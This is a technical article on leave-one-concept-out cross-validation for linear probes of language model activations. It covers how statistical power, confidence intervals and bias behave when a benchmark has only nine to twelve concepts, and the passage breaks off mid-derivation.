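# Leave-one-concept-out cross-validation in probing benchmarks with nine to twelve concepts: statistical power and pitfalls

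## Background: probes, concepts and leaving one concept out

Leave-one-concept-out cross-validation checks whether a finding about some of the concepts inside a language model carries over to concepts that researchers have not yet tried. A concept here is a property that a text can have or lack, such as negation or toxicity. Researchers take a benchmark with K concepts, fit a classifier or a rule on K−1 of them, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until they have held out each concept once.

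"Leave-one-concept-out cross-validation" is not a standard name. Statisticians write about leave-one-out and leave-one-group-out cross-validation, and language model researchers use labels such as "leave-one-category-out" for much the same thing. With this method, a benchmark with nine to twelve concepts gives only nine to twelve rounds of testing, however many texts it contains.

### Activations, probes and steering

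A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the list is 4,096 numbers long. To get a single list for a whole sentence, researchers usually keep the last token's list or average the lists of all its tokens, a step called pooling.

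Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, describe a probe as a lightweight classifier or regressor that predicts some property from frozen activations. "Frozen" means that the language model itself stays as it is and only the probe changes during training. Most probes are linear: the probe multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a weight, adds everything up and adds a constant,

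s = w·h + b,

and a high s counts as a sign that the concept is present. The weights come from labelled examples, some with the concept (positives) and some without it (negatives). Logistic regression is a common way of choosing them. A cruder way is to average the activations of the positives, average those of the negatives and subtract. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a large comparison of such methods, found this difference in means to be among the best at detecting concepts. Either way, w points in some direction in the space of activations, and researchers treat it as the concept's direction.

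Probes are kept simple because a flexible enough classifier could learn the concept from the labels alone, and its success would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the language model. Even a linear probe has this problem when there are few examples. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained linear probes to tell politically sensitive prompts from matched controls, using 48 prompts with thousands of activations each. The probes reached 100% accuracy on their training prompts, but so did probes for Qwen3-8B trained on randomly shuffled labels, at nearly every layer. Training accuracy was therefore uninformative, and the probes had to be judged on held-out prompts. On those, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, which is chance, while probes trained on the true labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models.

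The usual metric for a probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative, 0.5 is chance, and a value clearly below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negatives higher than positives. With 500 positives and 500 negatives there are 250,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.79 means that the positive scores higher in 79% of them.

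AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, which matters when a probe is applied to a new concept. The probe's scores may all shift up or down on that concept, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but can sharply reduce accuracy at the old cut-off. A good AUROC on a new concept therefore shows that the probe ranks the examples well, but anyone who needs yes-or-no answers still has to find a cut-off for that concept.

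Researchers can also use a concept's direction to steer the model. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text, replacing h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. They then check whether the output contains more of the concept. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines that take v straight from a trained probe. A direction that detects a concept well may still steer poorly. Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, measured detection and steering for 17 concepts and found the steering effects much weaker than the detection scores for most of them. How well a concept can be steered is therefore a separate property, and it would be useful to predict it without running the steering experiment.

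### What a probing benchmark contains

A probing benchmark has K concepts, each with its own m labelled examples. Agarwal's benchmark has K = 17 concepts, including hedging, toxicity, academic tone and negation density. Each concept has 700 positive and 700 negative passages for training and 300 of each for testing, so m = 2,000.

Some benchmarks are much smaller. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, used a ten-concept portion of AxBench, with concepts such as "references to JSON objects". Each concept has 36 positives, 36 random negatives and two to eight hard negatives, which are texts on a related subject that avoid the concept itself. The ten concepts have 768 examples in all. Balasubramanian and Feizi computed one AUROC per concept and averaged the ten.

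A "concept" in a benchmark includes the examples someone chose for it, so the meaning of its score depends a good deal on the negatives. In that comparison, an activation oracle, which is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, had a mean AUROC of 0.877 against all the negatives and 0.756 against the hard ones alone. The ten concepts had the same names and the same positives both times.

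A benchmark can have many examples per concept (large m) but few concepts (small K). *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used 2,000 labelled sentences from company reports and news for each of three concepts: environmental, social and governance content. Its linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of 0.985, 0.972 and 0.913, with 95% margins of 0.005, 0.007 and 0.014. Another 10,000 sentences per concept would narrow those margins but would not close the gap between governance and the other two, which is far too large to be sampling noise. The standard deviation of the true scores across concepts is the between-concept spread, and adding examples per concept does not reduce it.

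### The procedure

For each concept k from 1 to K:

1. Take concept k out of the benchmark, with all its examples.
2. Delete from the remaining data any text that also occurs among the examples of concept k.
3. Fit the probe or rule on the other K−1 concepts. Every choice that depends on data belongs in this step, including the choice of layer and of any tuning parameter.
4. Apply the result, unchanged, to concept k and record how it does.
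5. Put concept k back.

Each pass through these steps is a fold. Step 2 is needed because probing datasets often share texts between concepts, so taking out a concept by name would leave many of its texts in the training data. Wu and colleagues reused the same negative examples across concepts to save on the cost of generating them, and half of the 2,000 sentences for each of Hazenoot and colleagues' concepts also appear in the sets for the other two. Step 3 guards against a less obvious leak, in which somebody picks the layer that works best on the held-out concepts and then reports the score at that layer as a held-out score.

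The *LeaveOneGroupOut* function in the Python library scikit-learn takes a group label for each example and returns one split per group, so it handles steps 1 and 5 if the user passes in concept numbers as the labels. It splits by these labels alone, so the user still has to deal with duplicate texts and any problems caused by choices made before calling it.

### New examples and new concepts

The more common way to test a probe is to split the examples at random. Hazenoot and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Agarwal all did this within each concept, so that a probe trained on some sentences about governance, for example, was tested on other sentences about governance. The score then measures how well the probe does on new examples of a concept it was trained on. Pooling all the concepts before splitting at random has the same effect, since nearly every concept appears in both the training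 and test sets.

The same distinction comes up wherever data fall into groups. *Cross-validation*, a page of scikit-learn's user guide, gives the example of medical data with several samples from each patient. A model flexible enough to learn the peculiarities of individual patients will score well on further samples from those patients but may fail on a new one. Testing for this requires keeping every sample from the test patients out of training. The guide warns that the library's ordinary random-split function cannot account for groups.

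In text, the quirks tend to be subject matter. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) concerns probes that estimate language learners' proficiency from their writing. Learners often write in answer to exam questions, which vary with proficiency level, so an essay's topic is a strong clue to its writer's level. Under a random split, a probe can score well by using topic as a stand-in for proficiency. When a whole corpus is held out, the probe can still learn this shortcut in training, but the shortcut lowers its accuracy in the test.

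The effect of the split depends heavily on the task. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, tested the same probes with random splits and with held-out topics, using arguments about eight topics such as gun control and nuclear energy. Averaged over eight language models, F1 (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 100) was 0.5 points lower with held-out topics when the probe identified parts of speech, and 11 points lower when it classified arguments as for, against or neutral. No fixed correction can therefore convert a random-split score into a held-out one.

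### Two uses

Researchers can put the procedure to two quite different uses, and the word "fold" hides the difference.

In a transfer test, a probe trained on some concepts classifies the examples of another. This makes sense only if the positive label has a common meaning across the concepts. For example, there is no reason to expect a toxicity probe to respond to negation. Frank's prompts cover six topics, including Tibet, Hong Kong and COVID, and the probe has the same task in each, which is to separate politically sensitive prompts from controls. The topics therefore serve as the concepts, and a probe trained on five of them can sensibly classify prompts about the sixth. Each fold contains both positives and negatives, so it can be scored on its own. That score may be rough with Frank's 48 prompts, which average eight per topic, but it can be very precise with hundreds of examples per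 concept.

Across-concept prediction treats each concept as a single data point. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to predict which concepts would respond to steering. For each of 24 concepts, Billa measured an accessibility score and the largest change that steering produced in the probability of a target word. The accessibility score is how often the model's own output step gives the right answer when applied to the activations of an intermediate layer. The rank correlation between the two measures across concepts was 0.86 in Gemma-2-2B and as high as 0.91 in other models.

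A leave-one-concept-out test of a relationship like that fits a line to 23 of the concepts, predicts the steering effect for the 24th and compares the prediction with the measured effect. Each fold holds out a single data point, which isn't enough to compute an AUROC or a correlation, so it yields only one prediction error. Judging whether the rule works requires all 24 errors. Each concept's two numbers may be based on hundreds of prompts, which makes them more precise but doesn't add to the 24 data points.

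### An example with nine scores

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a benchmark has nine concepts with a common label and 1,000 test examples for each, half of them positive. A transfer test gives these nine held-out AUROCs, from best to worst:

0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52

Their mean is 0.79 and their standard deviation is 0.13.

Real probes produce similar spreads in scores across tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a separate probe for each of 25 tasks. The AUROCs averaged 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B, ranging from 0.52 to 0.93, and 0.84 in LLaMA 3.1 8B, ranging from 0.71 to 0.92. Each probe was trained and tested on the same task, so these results do not show that a probe would do as well on a task it had never trained on.

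Each of the nine scores is the concept's true score plus sampling error. The true score is the AUROC that the probe would have with unlimited test examples of that concept, and the error comes from having only 1,000. This error is typically between 0.01 and 0.02, so almost all of the 0.13 is between-concept spread. Sampling error is too small to explain why the probe is good on the first few concepts and close to useless on the last.

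If someone wants to use the probe on a tenth concept that has no labels, the mean score of 0.79 is an unreliable guide to how well it will do. Six of the nine concepts scored higher than the mean and three scored lower, one of them barely above chance. Testing each of the nine on 100,000 examples would determine their scores to the third decimal place but leave the tenth almost as uncertain as before. How well we can predict the tenth score depends on how precisely we can estimate the spread across concepts from nine scores, and on how the nine concepts were chosen.

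## Exact calculations: what nine to twelve concepts can establish

The nine concepts in the example are a sample of all the concepts on which someone might want to use the probe, so small-sample statistics can quantify what we can conclude from their scores. Most of the resulting figures depend on the number of concepts and hardly at all on the number of texts.

### The variance of the mean score

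Write the held-out score on concept k as

y_k = μ + c_k + e_k.

Here μ is the mean true score over all the concepts of interest, c_k is how far concept k's true score lies from that mean, and e_k is the sampling error. The standard deviation of c_k is the between-concept spread, σ_b. Sampling variance shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, so e_k has variance σ_w²/m, where σ_w measures the noise in a single example. (This is exact for accuracy and a good approximation for AUROC.)

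A single observed score then has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m, and averaging K independent scores divides this by K:

Var(mean score) = σ_b²/K + σ_w²/(Km).

K divides both terms, but m divides only the second. The formula is approximate for leave-one-concept-out scores because any two folds share K−2 training concepts, so their scores are not quite independent.

*Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) uses the same decomposition for psychology experiments, with participants in place of concepts and trials in place of examples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies it to language models that answer each test question several times, with questions in place of concepts and answers in place of examples. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of the mean by a third compared with one answer, and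 six cut it by five ninths. Adding more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

In the nine-score example, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.0136 and accounts for 1% of the variance of the scores. σ_b is therefore about 0.13, and σ_w is about 0.43 (0.0136 times the square root of 1,000).

### A ceiling on power

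As m grows, the second term of the formula approaches zero, but the first does not change. Power therefore rises towards a maximum below 100%, and only adding concepts can raise that maximum.

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a probe's mean AUROC differs from a fixed reference value, and the true mean is 0.10 above that value. The researcher runs a two-sided t test at the 5% level on the K scores. The spreads are the same as in the example (σ_b = 0.13, σ_w = 0.43).

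| Concepts | Examples per concept | Standard error of the mean | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 0.051 | 41% |
| 9 | 100 | 0.046 | 49% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 0.044 | 52% |
| 9 | unlimited | 0.043 | 53% |
| 12 | 30 | 0.044 | 55% |
| 12 | unlimited | 0.038 | 68% |

Twelve concepts with 30 examples each (360 labelled texts) give slightly more power than nine concepts with unlimited examples. Even with unlimited examples, 80% power requires a true margin of about 0.14 with nine concepts and about 0.12 with twelve.

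How soon extra examples stop helping depends on the ratio of the two spreads. One of Baker and colleagues' datasets has a ratio close to the example's. In it, 504 people did the Iowa Gambling Task, repeatedly choosing cards from good and bad decks, and the spreads were 0.47 within a person and 0.15 between people. Going from 5 to 40 trials per person halved the number of people needed for the same power, from 400 to 200, but going from 40 to 100 gained little. Most probing benchmarks are well past the point where more examples help much. Balasubramanian and Feizi's ten concepts have only about 77 examples each, but even then, with the example's spreads, sampling error would make up only about an eighth of the variance of their mean.

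Psychologists know this ceiling from experiments in which a sample of participants responds to a sample of stimuli. Power does not approach 100% as participants are added, and the maximum may be low if there are few stimuli. Two recent papers on language model evaluation found the same limit when raters are few. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses three annotators' ratings of emojis that language models produced for 290 sentences. Reaching the conventional reliability threshold of 0.8 would take 27 annotators, and with three annotators no number of sentences would reach it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks that use language models as judges, where some of the error comes from judges disagreeing about particular systems. Adding test items does not reduce this error, and the paper calls doing so "futile".

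### The interval for the nine scores

With nine scores, the standard 95% interval for the mean is

mean ± 2.306 × (standard deviation)/√9,

where 2.306 is the cut-off from the t distribution with eight degrees of freedom. For the example this is 0.793 ± 0.102, or 0.69 to 0.89. For twelve concepts with the same standard deviation the margin would be 0.084.

Treating all 9,000 examples as independent gives a standard error of 0.0045 and an interval of 0.78 to 0.80, which is less than a tenth as wide. That interval is valid for new texts about these nine concepts, but not for texts about other concepts.

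The gap is larger than those usually reported for language model benchmarks. Miller found that clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions, were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the naive ones on three benchmarks. The largest ratio was for DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such analyses, still gives the size of the problem as "more than 3x". In the nine-score example the ratio is almost ten, because each cluster has 1,000 examples and the clusters differ so much.

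Clustered standard errors fix most of this, but not all, when there are only nine clusters. If every concept has the same number of examples, Miller's formula reduces to the square root of the sum of the concept scores' squared deviations from their mean, divided by K. That gives a standard error of 0.042, where the t interval uses 0.044. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also smaller than the t interval's 2.306. Together, these differences make the interval a fifth too narrow. Even if concept scores were normally distributed, it would contain the true mean about 90% of the time instead of 95%. This can change a conclusion, because the narrower interval starts at 0.71 and excludes a reference value of 0.70 that the t interval includes. Resampling the nine concepts with replacement (the bootstrap) has much the same problem.

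In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested normal-theory and bootstrap intervals on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 data points, where they knew the true value. Both kinds of interval contained that value too rarely. Even at 100 data points, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. When questions were clustered, clustered standard errors did not correct the coverage in small samples.

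One weakness of the t interval is that it assumes roughly normal scores. The nine scores have a long lower tail, and nine values are too few to tell whether scores for concepts in general have such a tail or this one arose by chance.

The spread is also poorly known. Under the same assumption of normality, a standard deviation of 0.13 from nine scores is compatible with a true value from 0.09 to 0.25, and from twelve scores the range would be 0.09 to 0.22. A power calculation that takes σ_b from a small pilot benchmark inherits this uncertainty. If the true value is near 0.25, nine concepts would have much less power than the table above suggests.

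### Counting successes

Sometimes the claim is just a count of the concepts on which the probe "works", meaning that its held-out score passes a cut-off. The table below gives the main figures for counts and correlations with nine and twelve concepts.

| | K = 9 | K = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower 95% bound on the success rate if all concepts succeed | 72% | 78% |
| The same if one concept fails | 57% | 66% |
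| Successes needed in a one-sided 5% sign test | 8 | 10 |
| Power of that test if the true success rate is 80% | 44% | 56% |
| Power if the true success rate is 90% | 77% | 89% |
| Smallest significant correlation (two-sided 5%) | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| True correlation needed for 80% power | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.7 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.21 to 0.91 |

If a probe works on a share p of all concepts, it works on K randomly drawn ones with probability p^K. The lower bound in the first row is the p at which this probability is 5%, which is 0.05^(1/K). For nine concepts, the bound is about 72%, so a probe that fails on 28% of all concepts would still get a perfect record about one time in twenty.

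The textbook normal interval is unsuitable here because its width depends on p̂(1−p̂), where p̂ is the observed success rate. After nine successes out of nine, it runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian lower bounds after perfect records on nine and twelve concepts are 74% and 79%, a little above those in the table. The table uses the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, which they consider too cautious in practice, because its coverage never falls below the stated level.

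The sign test checks whether the probe succeeds on more than half of all concepts. If the true success rate were one half, the probability of eight or more successes out of nine would be 10/512 (2.0%), and the probability of seven or more would be 46/512 (9.0%). Significance at the 5% level therefore requires at least eight successes. With K = 12, it requires at least ten, because the probability of ten or more is 79/4,096 (1.9%).

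Because the number of successes must be a whole number, the test's false-positive rate is usually below 5%, and adding a concept can reduce its power. At a true success rate of 80%, power falls from 44% with nine concepts to 38% with ten, where significance requires nine successes. Eleven concepts also require nine, which gives a power of 62%, higher than with twelve. These differences are not a good basis for choosing K, but they are a reason to be wary of reading much into the difference between nine successes out of eleven and nine out of twelve, even though only the first is significant.

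In the nine-score example, all nine concepts pass a cut-off of 0.5, and the sign test gives a probability of 1/512. With a cut-off of 0.70, only seven pass, which isn't significant. The calculation is valid only if the researcher fixed the cut-off before looking at the scores. Counting passes also discards how far each score is above the cut-off, so 0.52 and 0.93 count the same against a cut-off of 0.5. A score of 0.52 with a sampling error of 0.018 may be above 0.5 only by chance.

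### Correlations across concepts

In across-concept prediction the natural summary is a correlation over K data points. The significance threshold comes from

t = r√(K−2)/√(1−r²),

which has K−2 degrees of freedom. Setting t to its 5% cut-off and solving for r gives 0.67 for nine concepts and 0.58 for twelve.

The usual method for calculating intervals and power is Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)), which makes the sampling error roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(K−3) for K concepts. An observed r of 0.7 becomes z = 0.867. With nine concepts, the 95% margin is 1.96/√6 = 0.80, so z lies between 0.07 and 1.67, which converts back to a correlation between 0.07 and 0.93. The result is statistically significant, but the interval is wide enough to include both an almost worthless concept-level predictor and a nearly perfect one.

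Significant results at this size can also exaggerate the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.5, which would be a useful finding, a study with nine concepts would detect it less than a third of the time. An observed positive correlation must be at least 0.67 to be significant, so every significant positive result would overstate the true value by a third or more. If nine-concept studies were published only when significant, the published correlations would be mostly large, whatever the true values were.

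Billa's correlation of 0.86 between accessibility and steering effect came from 24 concepts and has a confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.94. With nine concepts, the same correlation would have an interval of about 0.45 to 0.97. All these figures are for a plain correlation between two measurements on each concept, and leave-one-out predictions introduce additional biases.

### The rank of a new concept

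The calculations so far concern averages and rates. Someone who wants to use a probe on one new concept needs a statement about that concept's score, and can get one without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

If the K tested concepts and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, then each of the K+1 scores is equally likely to be the lowest (ignoring ties). The new concept therefore scores below all K tested concepts with probability 1/(K+1), regardless of the number of examples. This probability is 10% for nine concepts and 7.7% for twelve.

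For the nine-score example, this allows the claim, at 90% confidence, that a tenth concept will score at least 0.52, which is barely above chance. A 95% claim would need 1/(K+1) to be at most 5%, and so at least 19 concepts. With nine or twelve, the only 95% lower limit that ranks alone can give is the trivial one, an AUROC of 0. A two-sided claim has even lower confidence, because the new score lies between the lowest and highest existing scores with probability (K−1)/(K+1), which is 80% for nine concepts and about 85% for twelve.

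The 10% is an average over all possible sets of nine concepts. In an unlucky set, far more than 10% of other concepts may score below the lowest of the nine. With 95% confidence, we can say only that this share is below 28% for nine concepts, or 22% for twelve. These bounds are the complements of the 72% and 78% in the table and follow from the same reasoning. If 28% of all concepts score below the worst of the nine, then all nine came from the other 72%, which has a probability of 0.72^9, or about 5%.

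Assuming a normal distribution allows a 95% prediction interval to be calculated at any K. For the example, the interval is 0.793 ± 2.306 × 0.132 × √(1 + 1/9), or 0.47 to 1.11. The upper limit exceeds 1, the maximum possible AUROC, so the assumption is wrong here.

Exchangeability is also an assumption, and it fails if, for example, the benchmark's builders picked concepts they expected to be easy. Even if they drew the concepts at random, the rank argument holds only approximately for leave-one-out scores.

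### Why leave-one-out scores fit the rank argument only roughly

The argument is exact when a single fixed probe scores all K+1 concepts. In leave-one-concept-out, a different probe scores each of the K concepts, and a final probe, normally trained on all K concepts rather than K−1, scores the new one. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) calls a new error "not quite comparable" with the leave-one-out errors because the final model always has one more training point.

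One more training concept will usually help a little, which makes the rank argument conservative, but this isn't guaranteed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, studied the standard leave-one-out interval (the "jackknife"), which takes the final model's prediction and adds a margin based on the leave-one-out errors. They constructed a fitting method that is always less accurate with n training points than with n−1, and the jackknife interval for this method never contains the new value. The example is artificial, but they also found very poor coverage in simulations with ordinary least squares when the number of data points was close to the number of input variables. These numbers are also close when a rule with several concept-level predictors is fitted to eight concepts.

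Their remedy, the jackknife+, uses the leave-one-out models themselves to predict the new case. For a rule that predicts how well a concept can be steered, it works like this:

1. For each concept i, fit the rule on the other K−1 concepts and record the absolute error R_i on concept i.
2. Apply each of the K rules to the new concept, which gives K predictions p_i.
3. Compute p_i − R_i and p_i + R_i for every i.
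4. For a target error rate α, count up α(K+1) places, rounded down, among the values p_i − R_i to get the lower end. Count up (1−α)(K+1) places, rounded up, among the values p_i + R_i to get the upper end.

With nine concepts and α = 10%, the interval runs from the smallest p_i − R_i to the largest p_i + R_i. With α = 5%, the rank limit applies again. Step 4 requires the tenth smallest of nine values, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinite.

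Barber and colleagues proved that the jackknife+ interval contains the new value with probability at least 1−2α for any distribution and any fitting method that ignores the order of the data. With nine concepts, the highest target coverage that still gives a finite interval is 90%, and the guaranteed coverage is 80%. With twelve, the target is 92% and the guarantee is 85%. A more cautious variant, the jackknife-minmax, uses the lowest and highest of the K predictions and guarantees the full 1−α, but its interval is wider.

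In practice, the jackknife+ usually comes close to its target coverage. Barber and colleagues showed that both it and the plain jackknife do so when the fitting method is stable, meaning that removing one training point seldom changes the prediction for a new point by much. Stability is less plausible with nine training points than with a thousand, because removing one of nine concepts removes 11% of the data.

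The data in a transfer test are grouped, because each concept contributes many examples. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) introduces a method for such data called hierarchical conformal prediction. It requires the groups to be exchangeable with one another and the observations within each group to be exchangeable too. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of schools in no particular order, with the students in each school also in no particular order.

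The method trains a model on some of the groups and measures its errors on the remaining K₁ groups. Each of these calibration groups gets a total weight of 1/(K₁+1), split equally among its observations. The last 1/(K₁+1) goes to an infinite error, which represents the unseen group. The margin for a new observation is the 1−α quantile of these weighted errors. If 1/(K₁+1) is larger than α, the quantile is infinite and the method returns the whole range of possible values.

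Because the same model scores the calibration groups and the new one, the guaranteed coverage is the full 1−α, but fewer groups remain for calibration. With nine concepts split into four for training and five for calibration, the infinite error has a weight of one sixth, so the margin is infinite at any level above 83%. At lower levels, the margins are conservative. By Mallick and colleagues' formula, a nominal 80% margin with five calibration groups is the 96% quantile of the observed errors. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with a target of 80%, actual coverage was 85.5% with 20 groups, half of them for calibration, and 81.3% with 100 groups. Leaving out the infinite error lowered coverage with 20 groups to 76.6%.

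In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches on real data with few groups, estimating dopamine concentrations from electrode currents. They had 15 electrodes with about 20,000 readings each, and trained on five at a time and tested on the other ten. They required the intervals to contain at least 95% of the readings on a new electrode, for all but a chosen share of electrodes, which is a stronger guarantee than average coverage. A leave-one-electrode-out version of the jackknife-minmax gave narrower intervals than a split into training and calibration electrodes. In a second task, on wildlife photographs with 50 training groups, the split gave narrower intervals.

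When the tolerated share of failing electrodes was set below about a third, the split method returned 0 to 2,000 nanomolar, the entire range of the data, for every reading. A limit of this kind follows from the rank argument, because with two electrodes left for calibration, the smallest failure rate anyone can guarantee is 1/(2+1), or one third. The 20,000 readings per electrode did not change this limit.

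## Biases of leave-one-out scores when folds are few: derivations and simulations

Most of the calculations so far treated the K held-out scores as independent, which is only approximately true. The overlap between training sets usually makes the standard error too small. In across-concept prediction, it also lowers the scores, so a rule with no predictive value scores below chance. Choosing layers or predictors using all the concepts, including the held-out one, raises the scores and makes such a rule appear to work.

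### Overlapping training sets

Any two training sets share all but one of their K−1 concepts, which is seven of eight with nine concepts and ten of eleven with twelve. An odd concept that pulls the probe in a bad direction is in the training set of every fold except its own, so it can lower all the other scores together.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, describe this as each observation having two roles. It affects the average through its own test result and through the models it helps train.

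Suppose that each held-out score has variance v and that any two of them have covariance c. Then

Var(mean score) = v/K + (K−1)c/K.

The usual estimate of the variance of the mean score is the squared standard deviation of the K scores divided by K. If each score has variance v and each pair of scores has covariance c, the expected value of this estimate is (v−c)/K, which is too small by c. Even when the correlation c/v is only 0.1, the true standard error is about 41% larger than the usual estimate for nine concepts and 53% larger for twelve.

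One run of cross-validation does not contain enough information to estimate c and add it back. If the shared training concepts raise all nine scores by 0.03, the scores look the same as they would if the true mean μ were 0.03 higher. The product of two different scores has expected value c + μ², and nothing else in the data separates c from μ². *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves more generally that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

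People who want a correction anyway often use the one from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. It replaces the factor 1/K in the variance of the mean with

1/K + (test size)/(training size).

In leave-one-concept-out cross-validation, the second term is 1/(K−1), so the standard error grows by 46% for nine concepts and 45% for twelve. The interval for the nine-score example would widen from 0.69–0.89 to 0.65–0.94.

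Nadeau and Bengio derived this correction for repeated random splits of a single pool of examples, where the same example can be in many test sets. Leave-one-concept-out tests each concept once, and most of the variation in its scores may come from some concepts being harder than others. Applying the correction here assumes a correlation of 1/K between any two scores. In the nine-score example, this implies that training on a new set of concepts would typically move all the scores up or down together by about 0.05. A shared shift of that size is possible, but we cannot verify it from the nine scores. The corrected interval is best used to check whether a conclusion holds under a fair amount of dependence between scores.

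O'Connell and Speiser's results suggest that leave-one-out doesn't give a more variable average score than holding out three of twelve concepts at a time, even though its training sets are more similar. They split the variance into a part from sampling the data and a part from randomly assigning observations to folds. The second part is zero for leave-one-out because there is only one possible assignment. To a first approximation, the variance doesn't depend on the number of folds, and under fairly mild conditions leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any such scheme. These results may not fully apply to concepts, because the theory assumes independent draws from a population and the approximation ignores the joint effects of several observations, which may not be small when a probe trains on only eight concepts.

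### What the average score estimates

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many hypothetical training sets, rather than the error of the one model at hand. For a given set of inputs, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. A researcher would therefore learn just as much about their own model by cross-validating another dataset with the same inputs and freshly drawn outcomes. So it can be wrong to treat the cross-validated mean as the expected performance of the final probe, as researchers often do.

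Their proof doesn't cover probes trained by logistic regression, but the distinction still applies. The mean of 0.79 in the nine-score example describes the procedure of training this kind of probe on eight concepts drawn from the same source. A researcher needs this to compare two probing methods. Someone about to deploy a particular probe wants to know whether its nine training concepts were a lucky or an unlucky set, and the mean gives little information about that.

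Bates and colleagues also tested the usual intervals on simulated data with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Intervals from ten-fold cross-validation should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The observations had no group structure, so the failure came entirely from reusing the same data for training and testing. Probes also have far more features than most small benchmarks have examples, and a benchmark grouped by concept has this problem in addition to the spread between concepts.

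### Simulated error bars

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, ran a similar check for brain imaging, where studies often have fewer than 100 samples. The simulation drew samples from two overlapping classes, set so that a linear classifier would be right about 75% of the time. Varoquaux cross-validated the classifier on a small dataset, measured its accuracy on 10,000 new samples, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table compares the error bar that a researcher would calculate from the spread across folds with the range that held 90% of the actual errors, both in percentage points.

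| Samples | Leave-one-out, calculated | Leave-one-out, actual | 50 random splits, calculated | 50 random splits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

The calculated error bar was about 0.73 times as wide as it should have been for leave-one-out, and 0.26 times as wide for 50 random splits that each tested on 20% of the data. Repeating the splits makes the estimate slightly more accurate, but the formula treats the 50 results as independent. Holding out random pairs from nine concepts 36 times and dividing the standard deviation by √36 would make the error bar too narrow for the same reason.

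*Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of chemical compounds, adapted these simulations to AUROC. It again found that error bars based on the folds were often too narrow, even with artificial data, well-behaved distributions and folds of equal size.

Most of the actual error comes from having few test cases. Varoquaux repeated the experiment with a perfect classifier, which used the true distributions and needed no training, and the errors were nearly as large. A better classifier or splitting scheme would therefore not have removed them. The same holds for a rule that predicts whether a concept can be steered. If the rule needs no fitting and is right for 75% of all concepts, its score on nine concepts will fall between five and nine correct about 95% of the time.

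### Predicting each concept from the mean of the others

In across-concept prediction, overlapping training sets also distort the score itself. The simplest case is a rule that uses no information about the held-out concept and predicts its outcome as the mean of the other K−1 outcomes. Let y_k be the outcome for concept k, such as its steering effect, and let ȳ be the mean over all K concepts. The prediction is

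ŷ_k = (Kȳ − y_k)/(K−1).

Only the term −y_k/(K−1) in this expression changes from one concept to the next, so the predictions are a decreasing linear function of the outcomes. The correlation between them is therefore −1, whatever the data. For the nine AUROCs in the earlier example, the best concept (0.93) gets a prediction of 0.776, and the worst (0.52) gets 0.828, the highest of the nine.

The prediction errors follow from the same formula:

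y_k − ŷ_k = (K/(K−1)) × (y_k − ȳ).

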